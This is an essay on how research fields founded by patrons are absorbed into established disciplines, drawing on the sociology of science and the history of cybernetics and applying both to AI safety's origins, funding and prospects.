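# Absorption of patron-created fields into established disciplines, and the prospects of AI safety

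## Patron-built fields and what it means to absorb one

A patron-built field is a research field whose first jobs, meetings and training depended mainly on one or a few patrons, such as foundations, wealthy donors or state agencies. The patrons' money and choices start the field, or keep it alive, before universities would do so themselves. Several twentieth-century fields began this way, including cybernetics and cognitive science, and scholars in older disciplines later took over much of what the patrons had paid for. Absorption is this movement of a field's ideas, people, institutions or problems into an established discipline, called its host.

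AI safety, research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, is a recent field that began in a similar way. A few philanthropic donors paid for a large part of its early growth. Computer science departments, government institutes and AI companies now all employ people to do work under that name, which raises the question of whether the field is being absorbed, as its predecessors were. The answer depends heavily on what counts as absorption, which depends on what a discipline is.

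### What separates a discipline from a topic

The smallest unit here is the specialty. In an encyclopedia article on the concept of a discipline, Hammarfelt quotes a definition of a specialty as a fairly small, self-organising group of researchers who study the same topics, go to the same conferences, and read and cite one another. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated that such a group had about 100 authors; later estimates range from 250 to 600.

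A specialty can exist without anyone's permission, but a discipline more or less needs it, because a discipline controls jobs. The sociologist Jacobs (2013), in *In Defense of Disciplines*, defines a discipline as a broadly accepted field of study with its own degree-granting department in a large number of colleges and universities. By his count, 812 American colleges offered a bachelor's degree in physics in 2009, and only 119 offered one in astronomy or astrophysics. Because this definition doesn't consider intellectual standing, it makes physics a secure discipline and astronomy a shaky one, despite astronomy's age and prestige.

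A department is the local branch of a discipline, the unit within one university that teaches the subject, awards its degrees and chooses its professors. *The Marketplace of Ideas* (Menand, 2010) dates this arrangement to the years between 1870 and 1915, when American universities set up departments and their professors founded national associations for their disciplines (modern languages in 1883, history in 1884, economics in 1885). According to *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (Brint et al., 2012), such departments were an American invention and spread slowly to Europe and Asia.

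The power to award doctorates, posts and tenure (a permanent appointment, which colleagues grant after some years of probation) matters because it influences which problems researchers choose, as demography shows. Demographers have a scholarly association, respected journals and regular conferences. But in the United States, according to Jacobs, they have no undergraduate degree, no stand-alone departments and only a handful of doctoral programmes. A new demographer therefore has to look for work in a department of sociology, or perhaps economics or public health. Mostly sociologists will read the application and, some years later, vote on tenure. A sensible student anticipates this and picks a dissertation topic that sociologists will find interesting, so research shifts toward the problems sociologists consider central, even if nobody forbids the others.

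The social theorist Stephen Turner, whom Jacobs quotes, calls disciplines cartels because they organise a market for students and shut out job-seekers trained elsewhere. He thinks interdisciplinary efforts so often fail because they lack such a protected market. Jacobs finds this too harsh, because departments still need undergraduates, the goodwill of deans and the respect of colleagues in other departments, and nobody enforces the boundaries between fields such as sociology and political science.

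Hiring data give Jacobs considerable support. Even if disciplines act as a cartel, they hire many people trained in other fields. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore traced 107,039 tenure-track faculty at doctorate-granting American universities from 2011 to 2023 and found that 37% worked outside the field of their doctorate. The figure is that high partly because the study divides academia into 116 fields, but with only ten broad domains it is still 17%.

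Most hiring across fields is between neighbouring ones, though. In the same data, hiring between two fields fell by 64% for each standard deviation of extra distance between their publications. People who changed field took on average 1.8 years longer to get their first tenure-track post. Of these people, 77.5% kept their research topic, so most of the moves were a change of label. The data cover only people who got a post and leave out those who gave up. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025), a study of 32,977 newly hired faculty, reports the barriers named in its title and finds that doctorates in mathematics and computing are the least interdisciplinary of any area. That last finding matters for AI safety because its nearest host discipline is computer science.

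Money influences what researchers study. Jacobs cites a rather embarrassed admission from 1969 that "research emphases in social science tend to go where the money is". A foundation can quickly fund fellowships, conferences and a research centre, but it normally cannot confer a doctorate or vote on tenure. It can endow a chair, but a department usually chooses who holds it. The patron's influence over what young researchers work on therefore lasts only as long as its grants, unless an existing department adopts the field or the field acquires departments of its own.

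### Four things a host can take

A field consists of at least four things: its ideas (including methods), its people, its institutions (centres, journals, posts, degree programmes) and the problem that its founders and patrons set out to solve. An established discipline can absorb some of these without the others, so absorption can be partial.

The literature on disciplines offers some support for this. Hammarfelt reports that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin suggested a discipline's content and its institutions take turns sustaining it. In Toulmin's view, an institution can carry a discipline through a theoretical crisis, and a theory can outlive its institution by moving to another one. Birger Hjørland, writing about psychology, adds that a discipline can continue and even grow after its members abandon its founding criteria.

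Suppose a foundation, alarmed that wildfires keep destroying towns, creates a field called "fire-spread studies" by setting up an institute and a journal and funding ten fellows. Twenty years later, the foundation's money runs out.

Statisticians use the institute's models to describe how rumours and diseases spread, and they teach them to every graduate student, so the ideas are flourishing. Four of the fellows got tenure in forestry departments for work on tree growth. A university has taken over the institute and the journal and renamed both after environmental modelling. But towns burn as before, and nobody in any of these places has the job of preventing it.

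Fire-spread studies was a success judged by citations, and probably also by the careers of its fellows, but the foundation's trustees might feel cheated. The opposite could also have happened. A state fire service might have solved the founding problem with better building codes, ignoring the models and hiring none of the fellows. The field would then have vanished, but its mission (the practical problem it was founded to solve) would have been accomplished.

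### Where a field can end up

Four outcomes are worth distinguishing. The examples illustrate the outcomes only; patrons did not necessarily found these fields.

- The field becomes an independent discipline. Library and information science went this way, in one account that Hammarfelt cites, after starting as a mixture of literary studies, psychology, sociology, management and computer science.
- It becomes a subfield of one host. Psychologists annexed the study of personality and motivation like this, and the historian Kurt Danziger remarks that they found it much easier to annex such areas institutionally than to assimilate them intellectually.
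- Several hosts divide it, as sociology, economics, public health and others have divided demography.
- It survives in centres outside the departments. When Jacobs wrote, translational medicine (the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments) had journals, societies and a $370 million complex for over eight hundred investigators at the University of Pennsylvania. By his account it had no doctoral programmes and no departments at all.

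Real fields mix these, and sociologists have several theories about what pushes a specialty towards one or another. A field can also disappear. Jacobs thinks this rarely happens to a discipline that loses out within a university, but he is writing about disciplines with departments, and a field that depends on grants lacks that protection.

Five historical fields show how much the outcomes can vary. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took shape at meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation funded between 1946 and 1953. Engineers, computer scientists, biologists and social scientists later took up different parts of it. Operations research began when scientists helped the British and American armed forces use radar, convoys and bombers better in the Second World War, and much of it became a mathematical subject in universities. Area studies, which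 combined the languages, history and politics of a single world region, grew in the United States on money from the Ford Foundation and the federal government, but the older departments regained control of hiring. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped bring psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists together in cognitive science, which psychologists came to dominate. The John M. Olin Foundation funded programmes in law and economics, the economic analysis of legal rules, at leading American law schools, and the subject stayed there.

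Operations research differs from the other fields here because its patron was the military. Generals and admirals needed answers they could use within weeks, and they could see for themselves whether a convoy got through. Few foundations are in that position. The case is therefore better evidence about what happens when a field loses a demanding client than about philanthropy.

The five cases are included because historians have documented them well and because they ended differently, so they are not a random sample. A field that a foundation backed for six years and then dropped leaves historians little to work with. Counting outcomes across the five therefore wouldn't give the odds for a sixth. The cases can show that a given route exists and how people came to take it.

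### Where AI safety came from, and what its founders wanted

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, warned that increasingly capable machines were bringing the catastrophe of machine dominance closer. No field grew directly out of his warning. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, outside any university. Academics joined gradually. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. Most of their colleagues thought the subject was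 "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal.

The donors came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and that took up risks from AI early. Its best-known funder in this area is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer's account is not an outsider's, although it is hardly flattering.) In 2022 it became clear how exposed such a field can be. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2023) recounts how the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave large sums to effective altruist and related causes, then dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. The community carried on without it. States have since joined the patrons. A list of grantmakers in *Math for AI safety* (2026)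 includes the British government's AI Security Institute.

Machine-learning laboratories overlap with both of these stages. From the early 2010s, some of the people who worried about advanced AI took jobs at DeepMind, and later at OpenAI, which offered more computing power and freedom than universities could. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research then emerged alongside the companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) is openly hostile to the field and ties its intellectual roots to eugenics, but it agrees with Transformer that AI safety developed mainly outside the academy, with its own vocabulary and funding networks.

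The ordinary notion of a specialty therefore fits rather badly. *Scientific Specialties and Technical Systems* (1984) took up the complaint that this notion leaves out research outside universities. It proposed to speak instead of "technical systems", networks of people from several sectors who work on related technological problems under central administration. Its examples were nuclear waste research and solar cells. AI safety has no central administration, but the comparison is a reminder that its host need not be a discipline. The host could be a company, which cannot award doctorates but can hire people, give them problems and decide what they publish.

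The field's founders never shared a single mission. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Many who went to DeepMind wanted to build highly intelligent systems for humanity's benefit, a different ambition even where the fears were the same. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the philosophical worry into a technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists its five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift (a system continues to work when its inputs differ from the training data). Researchers can study all five on present-day systems without holding any view about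 extinction.

The disagreement over what counts as AI safety continues. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast a "Safety Conception", which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, with a "Catastrophic Conception", which is limited wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. They find that researchers and organisations often talk as if the narrower conception were true. Meanwhile, the field has widened in practice. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how it initially focused on alignment and later expanded, in response to critics, into technical AI governance and system safety.

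This makes AI safety harder to judge than fire-spread studies, where everybody knew the point was to save towns. A new method that keeps a model reliable on unfamiliar inputs, for example, falls clearly within the 2016 list, and on the Safety Conception it counts as AI safety if its makers meant it to reduce harm. But to someone who joined the field to prevent human extinction, the same method is at best a step, perhaps a small one, towards that goal.

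## Sociological theories of how specialties become disciplines or are absorbed

Researchers in a new specialty need jobs, colleagues and a chance to build a reputation. Sociologists disagree about which of these decides whether the specialty becomes a discipline or is absorbed into an existing one. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) lists five reasons why new research areas arise: a new instrument or technique, a job that combines two older ones, a close group working on a promising question, support from an influential interest group, and a new use for new knowledge. Several of these often operate together, so the theories are not mutually exclusive.

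Few of the theorists wrote directly about absorption. They mostly explained how new fields form, so we usually have to predict absorption by asking what would happen if one of their conditions for forming a field were missing.

### Taking an old method to a new job

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why experimental psychology became a discipline in Germany in the late nineteenth century but not in France or Britain, where people had similar ideas. They explained the difference mostly by academic vacancies. Physiology was a prestigious science in Germany, but by the 1870s fairly young men held most of its chairs. Philosophy had more openings but less scientific standing. Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist, took a chair of philosophy at Zurich in 1874 and another at Leipzig a year later.

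Wundt applied the experimental methods of physiology to philosophers' questions about the mind, which created a new professional role. Ben-David and Collins called this role hybridisation. Wundt could have become an ordinary philosopher, but he would have lost some standing as a scientist. His students made the new role permanent (Wundt was the main adviser on 186 theses in philosophy and psychology). In Britain, by contrast, an amateur with private means could study the mind without needing a profession.

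The theory implies that a separate discipline forms when the old field is crowded, a neighbouring field has vacancies, and people who move there would lose status if they simply adopted its ways. Researchers who can comfortably do the new work in their existing posts have little reason to build a new profession, so their discipline absorbs the ideas. A prosperous discipline should therefore absorb more new ideas than a crowded one.

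The historian Dorothy Ross disputed Ben-David and Collins's account of psychology's origins in the same journal a year later, and they replied. Patron-built fields complicate the account further, because a foundation can create the vacancies itself.

### From pairs and threes to a specialty

Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, looked at friendships and working ties more than vacancies. He studied the phage group, physicists and biologists who used phages (viruses that infect bacteria) to learn how genes carry information, and who helped found molecular biology. Harvey (2012) explains in *Social Research Glossary* that Mullins traced four kinds of tie: serious discussion of current research, joint authorship, the training of students, and work in the same laboratory. As these ties multiply, a group passes through four stages.

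The phage group shows how few people can be involved. Mullins described its network as pairs and groups of three. The head-counts in the list come from an account of the physicist Max Delbrück, the group's main organiser, in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993).

1. In a paradigm group, two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way, though they may never have met. Biochemists, geneticists and crystallographers were all studying large biological molecules in this fashion, without much contact.
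2. In a network, pairs and threes talk regularly and begin to recruit one another. Delbrück, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey formed the nucleus of the phage group in 1943.
3. A cluster has at least three researchers with doctorates, plus students, at one or a few institutions. It has a name and a culture that outsiders recognise. The first phage meeting, in 1947, attracted eight people.
4. A specialty has a regular way to train people and recruit them into posts that institutions define as belonging to it. About 130 students took the first ten phage courses, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. The annual meetings continued at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, until 1981, with hundreds of participants.

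Growing from eight people to hundreds took deliberate work. Delbrück realised in the early 1940s that ordinary university teaching would not bring him enough students soon enough, so he started a summer course. People came and went quickly, and even most of the earliest members did not stay. In the early 1950s, when the field could continue without him, Delbrück himself turned to the senses and chose to study how a fungus responds to light.

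Mullins thought that most groups never get this far. A group needs money, a research programme, an organiser and a place to train students. Until it has formal posts, it depends on personal ties and can break up when a few people move away. Success also breaks it up, because its students get jobs elsewhere and its members no longer know one another. Mullins says little about how the students' new employers affect the field, which is the part that matters most for absorption.

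Harvey criticizes the model severely, pointing out that historians identified the phage group only in retrospect and that Mullins treated each stage as leading to the next without help from the wider society. Mullins also did not ask how money reaches the scientists who need it. Yet a patron had a part even in the phage group, since Delbrück had come to the United States in 1937 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship.

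Harvey also describes a more deliberate process than the gradual growth of friendships. He writes that in 1933–34 Delbrück, Leo Szilard and other physicists decided that the future of their area of physics lay in biology, and set out to recruit biologists. More than forty per cent of the phage group were physicists. This looks much like Ben-David and Collins's account of people who carry the methods of one field into another, although the physicists seem to have moved more for intellectual reasons than because they lacked professorships.

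Historians have since looked beyond this one group. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* places the group among several centres in an international network. Creager (2009), in *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group*, follows radioactive isotopes through the field's history and gives instruments and materials a larger part than institutional histories do. If sharing a tool can keep researchers connected, a field might spread into many departments without passing through Mullins's stages.

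### Whose good opinion counts

Richard Whitley's *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) treats each science as a system in which people work for reputations, and the colleagues who control reputations also influence jobs and grants. A student who leaves a cluster for a department must therefore impress new colleagues. Whitley compared many sciences, so his theory doesn't rest on a single case as Mullins's does.

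His first variable is mutual dependence, or how much researchers need particular colleagues in order to succeed. They may need one another's results and techniques, and may need to persuade one another that their problem matters. Dependence rises when a few people control the expensive equipment or the leading journals, and falls when a researcher can get money and respect from several audiences.

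The second variable is task uncertainty, which is low when researchers agree on how to do the work, what a result means and which problems are important. Physics after 1945 combined high dependence with low uncertainty. Management studies had the reverse, with many audiences and little agreement. Economics was mixed, since economists shared a strict training in theory but tolerated much looser applied work at the edges of the field.

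Absorption therefore depends as much on how the host discipline is organised as on the strength of the new field. Suppose a researcher from fire-spread studies, the imaginary field whose founders wanted to stop wildfires destroying towns, applies to two departments. A tightly organised department will ask whether she has solved a problem it already recognises. A loosely organised one may hire her even if she hasn't, but its members agree on so little that it can't give her work much authority.

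On Whitley's account, a tightly organised host discipline should take the parts of a field that fit its methods and leave the rest. His account would be weaker if such a discipline gave posts and space in its leading journals to newcomers who kept their own standards. A patron, in his terms, is an additional audience, so researchers can care less about what the departments think while the grants last.

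### New fields as organised movements

The newcomers discussed so far mostly adapted to their circumstances, but Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, focus more on people who try to change them. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scientists or intellectuals. Drawing on studies of political movements and a varied set of successful and failed cases, they offer four propositions.

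The first is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the main tendencies of their day, because their status lets them risk a quarrel. One example given is ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations, which grew out of Harold Garfinkel's opposition to his own teacher, Talcott Parsons, the leading American theorist of his time. AI safety fits this pattern poorly, since Eliezer Yudkowsky had no academic standing when he began, but a single exception does not refute a claim about what is more likely.

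Second, a movement is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, such as jobs, money, prestige and places to publish. A patron can supply some of these quickly. But *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, points out that the members must eventually hold secure academic posts, which are harder to buy.

The third proposition is that a movement does better when its members have sustained contact with possible recruits, for instance in laboratories, at conferences and retreats, or in departments with graduate students. Delbrück's summer course fits this closely. It also shows that a movement can recruit outside a department, which helps patrons because they can pay for a summer course without needing a faculty vote.

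Last, success depends on framing, which means presenting ideas so that people already in the field see a connection with their own concerns. The fire-spread researchers will probably win more support from statisticians if they present their models as a contribution to general statistics than if they talk about burning towns.

Absorption can also begin here. Researchers who present their problem in the host discipline's terms may come to choose problems that suit those terms. This can lead to mission drift, in which problems the host rewards gradually replace the founding problem without anyone deciding that they should. Frickel and Gross measure success by prestige and institutional stability. They do not ask, as William Gamson did in his classification of protest movements, whether a group that won acceptance also got what it had demanded.

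Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a sympathetic blog post, argues that the "general theory" is a list of favourable conditions, with little on how particular institutions and networks produce a result. The criticism seems fair, because all four propositions could hold for a movement and still leave open whether it becomes a discipline with its own departments or is absorbed into an existing one.

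In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel called for studies that explicitly compare disciplines, countries and periods. He said that case studies, by design, do not produce knowledge that generalises, and that alone they reveal little about the wider institutions that shape a movement's fate. These limits also apply to his theory with Gross, since they built its propositions from case studies.

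Luke Muehlhauser, who was running Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute when it published the interview, also asked who might use such research in practice. Frickel thought the obvious users were academics who want to change the direction of their field, but he said the theory was still being developed. So at least one leader in AI safety was looking at the sociology of new fields well before most computer scientists took an interest in AI safety.

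### The market for professors

Frickel and Gross treat jobs as one resource among several, while Andrew Abbott treats them as nearly the whole explanation. In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2000), he argues that the system of disciplines will keep reproducing itself as long as members of a discipline do most of the hiring. American disciplines also organise undergraduate majors, so a department that lost its subject would lose its students as well as its jobs.

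Abbott also argues that there are far more problems than disciplines, and that a university with a department for every problem would be unmanageable. He adds that methods that work on many problems tend to outlast expertise in a single one. His example is criminology, which has a steady outside clientele and its own departments. Those departments hire sociologists, but sociology departments seldom hire criminologists.

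Stephen Turner's cartel argument similarly implies that a field without a protected market will depend on grants or on other departments' hiring. Mullins would probably agree, since his last stage also requires regular recruitment into defined posts. But Mullins expected a successful group to reach that stage, while Turner expects the existing departments to try to prevent it.

Jerry Jacobs agrees that interdisciplinary fields rarely replace departments, but he doesn't think disciplines are closed. In *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, he disputes the view of the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1969 described disciplines as tight clusters with neglected gaps between them. Campbell thought ambitious scholars stay near the centre of their field because that is where the rewards are. Jacobs replies that they also move into neglected areas, particularly when funding is available. For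 example, psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, political scientists and economists all study education, alongside the faculty of education schools.

When the grants end for a patron-built field that lies between disciplines, nobody will take it up if Campbell is right, but if Jacobs is right, several disciplines will, perhaps even before the grants end. Jacobs has the better evidence, at least for topics the public cares about. But even though five disciplines study schools, none of them has necessarily taken responsibility for improving schools.

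Departments are hard to replace because they do several jobs at once. Work in Progress' *New book — In Defense of Disciplines, by Jerry A. Jacobs* (2014) describes disciplines as connecting undergraduate majors, graduate degrees, departments and academic labour markets, in much the same form across American universities. A graduate of one department can therefore apply for jobs in many others. An interdisciplinary centre may do excellent research without offering its students comparable job opportunities. If enough universities created similar centres with their own degrees and hiring, the centre's field would have become a discipline.

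The same post holds that disciplines became dominant only at the end of the Second World War, decades after Menand's date for the first departments. The two dates are compatible, because departments could have existed long before disciplines became dominant. If the post is right, cybernetics and the other post-war fields encountered the disciplines just as they were becoming dominant.

Even a university founded on other principles faces pressure from the disciplines. The University of Sussex opened in 1961 with an interdisciplinary plan, and Tony Becher, who worked there, watched his colleagues modify it over the years in response to that pressure. But disciplines also gave scholars some independence from the market and the state, according to Brint et al. A researcher with tenure in an established department can keep working after a donor changes their mind.

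### Ideas that lose their authors

Ideas are harder to trace than people and posts, which appear in staff lists. Robert Merton explained why in the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, where he described obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so widely accepted that people stop citing its source. Later writers learn it from textbooks or colleagues and may credit whoever used it most recently. Merton drew the pattern from the history of ideas in general rather than from one field.

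A patron who judged a field by citations could therefore make a serious mistake. Citations may fall because people have stopped using the work, or because it is so widely used that they no longer cite it. To tell which has happened, a historian has to look for the idea itself in textbooks, software and standard procedures, and then trace it back to its source, since two groups can arrive at the same method separately.

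Obliteration by incorporation, the process Merton described, could happen to a field whose members never got a professorship or to one with a thriving department. The other theories are mainly about people and institutions, so they neither predict it nor rule it out. It is also poor evidence that a host has taken on a field's mission, because statisticians could use the fire-spread models every day without knowing that anybody had built them to protect towns.

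### Where the theories disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over outside money. Mullins treated a group's development as largely self-regulating, while Frickel and Gross made resources a condition of success. A good test would compare similar groups that suddenly lost a patron. If groups with a research programme and an energetic organiser survived equally well with or without replacement funds, that would support Mullins. The collapse of the Future Fund was close to such a loss, but AI safety still had other donors, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if they all left.

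Ben-David and Collins thought a shortage of jobs in the parent field pushed people into new fields, whereas Frickel and Gross's second proposition counts access to jobs as a help to new movements. Both can be true if scarcity starts a movement and plentiful jobs keep it going. Ben-David and Collins's account would be weakened if new disciplines regularly appeared where the parent field had plenty of vacant chairs. Frickel and Gross's would be weakened if movements prospered for decades without secure posts, money or places to publish.

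The role of grievance is harder to test. Delbrück and his colleagues hoped that biology might reveal new laws of physics, which sounds more like curiosity than complaint and so seems to count against the first proposition. A defender could answer that the phage group met too little resistance to be a movement. Because the definition allows this reply, the theory is harder to refute unless researchers decide which groups count as movements before they look at how those groups began.

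Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's hiring data are evidence against a strict cartel in the academic job market, but they omit the applicants whom departments rejected. A study of rejected applications could show whether equally good applicants with doctorates from outside the discipline regularly lose out. If they do, Turner's case would be stronger.

Whitley and Abbott would expect a host discipline to choose what it takes, and would look for that selection in the leading journals and in hiring. Jacobs would expect more competition between hosts. The best evidence would come from tracking all the members of a patron-built field from their first grant onwards, including those who left research. Citation data alone can't settle the question, for the reason Merton gave.

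### What to observe

Despite these disagreements, the theories direct attention to four things that an outsider can check without knowing how the story will end.

- Who awards posts. Absorption is likely if members of an older discipline make the appointments and decide on tenure. In practice this often means department chairs, whose influence on area studies the political scientist Robert Bates described in the 1990s.
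- Who reviews papers. Researchers learn what counts as good work from the people who accept or reject it. When a field's best papers go to the host's journals and conferences, the host's reviewers set the standard, even if a foundation still pays the authors.
- Who trains students. A field with its own doctorates can renew itself. One that relies on fellowships and summer courses can grow quickly, as the phage group did, but most of its recruits will have learned their methods, and their sense of an interesting problem, in another discipline.
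- Who pays. Several independent funders give researchers room to resist a host, and a single funder gives them room only until it loses interest. If the host's ordinary research budget replaces the patron's grants, the work may be safer than before, but the host can now decide which parts of it to continue.

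## How cybernetics was divided among other disciplines

Cybernetics had a generous patron and several famous members, but hardly anyone who could appoint a professor of it. Norbert Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took the name from the Greek word for steersman and made it famous with a 1948 book. He wanted one science to cover both machines and nervous systems. Some of his colleagues extended it to whole societies, often in ways he came to dislike.

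A steersman compares the ship's heading with the course he wants, moves the rudder to reduce the difference, and checks the heading again. This is feedback, in which information about a system's output is used to correct what the system does next. In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour could work this way. Scientists distrusted explanations by purpose because a goal lies in the future and can't cause anything yet. In a feedback loop, the action is caused by the error a moment earlier, so the cause comes before the effect as usual.

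### What the Macy Foundation paid for

Kate Macy Ladd endowed the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation in 1930 to advance medicine, which made it an unlikely patron for cybernetics. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics* traces its involvement to May 1942, when Frank Fremont-Smith of the foundation's medical office held a small meeting on hypnotism and conditioned reflexes. Rosenblueth described the work on feedback there. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later claimed that she was so excited during his talk that she didn't notice she had broken a tooth.

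After the war, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson pressed for a sequel, and the foundation paid for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953. McCulloch chaired them all. A core group of about 20 came from engineering, mathematics, medicine, the study of the nervous system and the social sciences, above all psychology. Over 40 guests also attended, most only once. The conferences usually lasted two days, and members spent more time arguing than presenting papers.

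Fremont-Smith wanted scientists from different fields to understand one another. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, he told the first meeting that each group was an experiment, which the foundation would repeat if it excited the members enough. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who wrote a history of the group's ideas, counted seventeen discussions on whether a logic machine is a good model of both brain and computer, eleven on human and social communication, seven on neuroses and other mental illness, and only four on information theory. Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann claimed that their theories would help economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist ever attended.

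### Feedback in control engineering

Control engineers design systems that keep something, such as a temperature or a flight path, where it should be. They already knew about feedback when the Macy group began to meet. Whitaker (2003), in an essay also titled *The Macy Conferences*, points out that electrical engineers had been analysing it for a couple of decades, and that the meetings apparently had no guest or talk on their work. Wiener's contribution was to claim that feedback applied far beyond engineering.

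Engineers kept the mathematics of cybernetics. They mainly worry about whether a feedback loop will settle. If an autopilot corrects a ship's heading too strongly or too late, the ship swings past its course, the autopilot corrects that too, and the swings may grow. An engineer can calculate how strong a correction is safe without deciding whether ships have purposes or whether governments steer in the same way.

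*A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) places Wiener's cybernetics within today's electrical engineering, where it covers everything from thermostats to automated assembly lines. But the engineers dropped its wider claims, and after the 1950s they largely avoided the word "cybernetics" too, according to Stephan's review of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015).

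### Information in psychology and neuroscience

Information theory also came mostly from outside the meetings. Claude Shannon developed it at Bell Laboratories, published it in 1948 and attended three of the ten conferences. He measured information by the uncertainty that a message removes. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

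H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin gives one bit of information per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only about 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result. The meaning of a message doesn't affect how many bits it carries.

In 1951 Donald MacKay, a guest at the conferences, started a debate by presenting a theory that tried to bring meaning back into information. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, the members who wanted to leave content out generally prevailed throughout the series. Some psychologists adapted. Alex Bavelas, who studied communication in small groups, arrived in 1948 as a follower of Gestalt psychology, which emphasises how people perceive wholes. Three years later he was replacing some of its vaguer concepts with stricter ones in the style of information theory.

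Neuroscientists kept the measure of information as a tool. They can show an animal a changing pattern, record the electrical pulses, or spikes, from one of its nerve cells, and calculate how many bits of uncertainty about the pattern the spikes remove. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in *Cybernetics* (1996), a page of online notes, that people would once have hailed *Spikes*, a book on this kind of work, as a masterwork of biological cybernetics. Now, he writes, it is just good neuroscience that uses some tools from information theory.

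Neuroscientists can do all this without believing that one science of communication covers nerves, telephone lines and societies. Shalizi doubts that this idea had much substance. He thinks communication in animals differs from communication in machines in the details, and that the remaining similarities are very general.

### Formal neurons in computing

McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts published their model of the neuron in 1943. A neuron in the model is either on or off. It switches on when the number of its active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold, unless an inhibitory input is active. With two excitatory inputs, A and B, it computes "A and B" if the threshold is 2 and "A or B" if the threshold is 1. With a threshold of 0 and a single inhibitory input, A, it computes "not A". A network of such neurons can therefore compute any formula of propositional logic, which suggested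 that a brain might reason in the same way.

The physiologist Ralph Gerard objected at the first Macy conference, and again at the seventh, that real brains work more with continuous quantities than with on-off signals. At the last conference, McCulloch reported strong arguments against his and Pitts's account of how nerve networks recognise shapes and musical chords, and conceded with good humour.

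Computer scientists needed the logic in cybernetics more than the biology. According to Umpleby, people who wanted to understand the brain split from people who wanted to write useful programs at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The programmers kept the idea that a machine could reason by formal rules, but most of them gave up on imitating nerve cells and wrote programs for ordinary computers.

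Artificial neurons later returned, however, and today's leading AI models are networks of them. These networks are distantly descended from the 1943 model and learn by adjusting the connections between neurons. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan as saying that Wiener's agenda, with its ties to statistics and control theory, has come to dominate under the name of a rival. He expected this to be temporary. An idea that a host discipline drops can therefore return, though this one took decades.

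### Conversation without posts

Engineers had studied feedback before the war, McCulloch and Pitts had published in 1943, and Shannon worked for a telephone company. The foundation's money mainly gave these ideas an audience, especially among social scientists, but it didn't give anyone a job. Whitaker observes that the mathematicians and psychologists who attended the conferences kept those professions, and that nobody left claiming to be a "cybernetician".

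Max Delbrück, the organiser of the phage group, attended one of these meetings, the fifth conference. Von Neumann wanted a geneticist in the core group and chose him, but Delbrück never returned. In the 1960s he called it "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane", though his opinion may have hardened by then. His own summer course trained newcomers, whereas the Macy conferences brought together people who mostly had careers already.

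A few universities set up cybernetics programmes. Heinz von Foerster, who edited the conference proceedings, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958. It became the leading American centre for cybernetics and produced graduates, including Umpleby. Then the Mansfield Amendment cut off government money for research without a military mission, and the laboratory closed in 1974. Umpleby says that American programmes usually failed to survive their founder's retirement or death, and that established disciplines often see fields like cybernetics as a threat. Hostility from other disciplines may have played a part, but a programme that depends on one professor and one kind of grant is fragile even without it.

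A department also has to decide what to teach. Umpleby admits that cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, another review of Kline's book, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes cybernetics as suffering from being too many things at once, including a worldview, a theory of automation and a fad.

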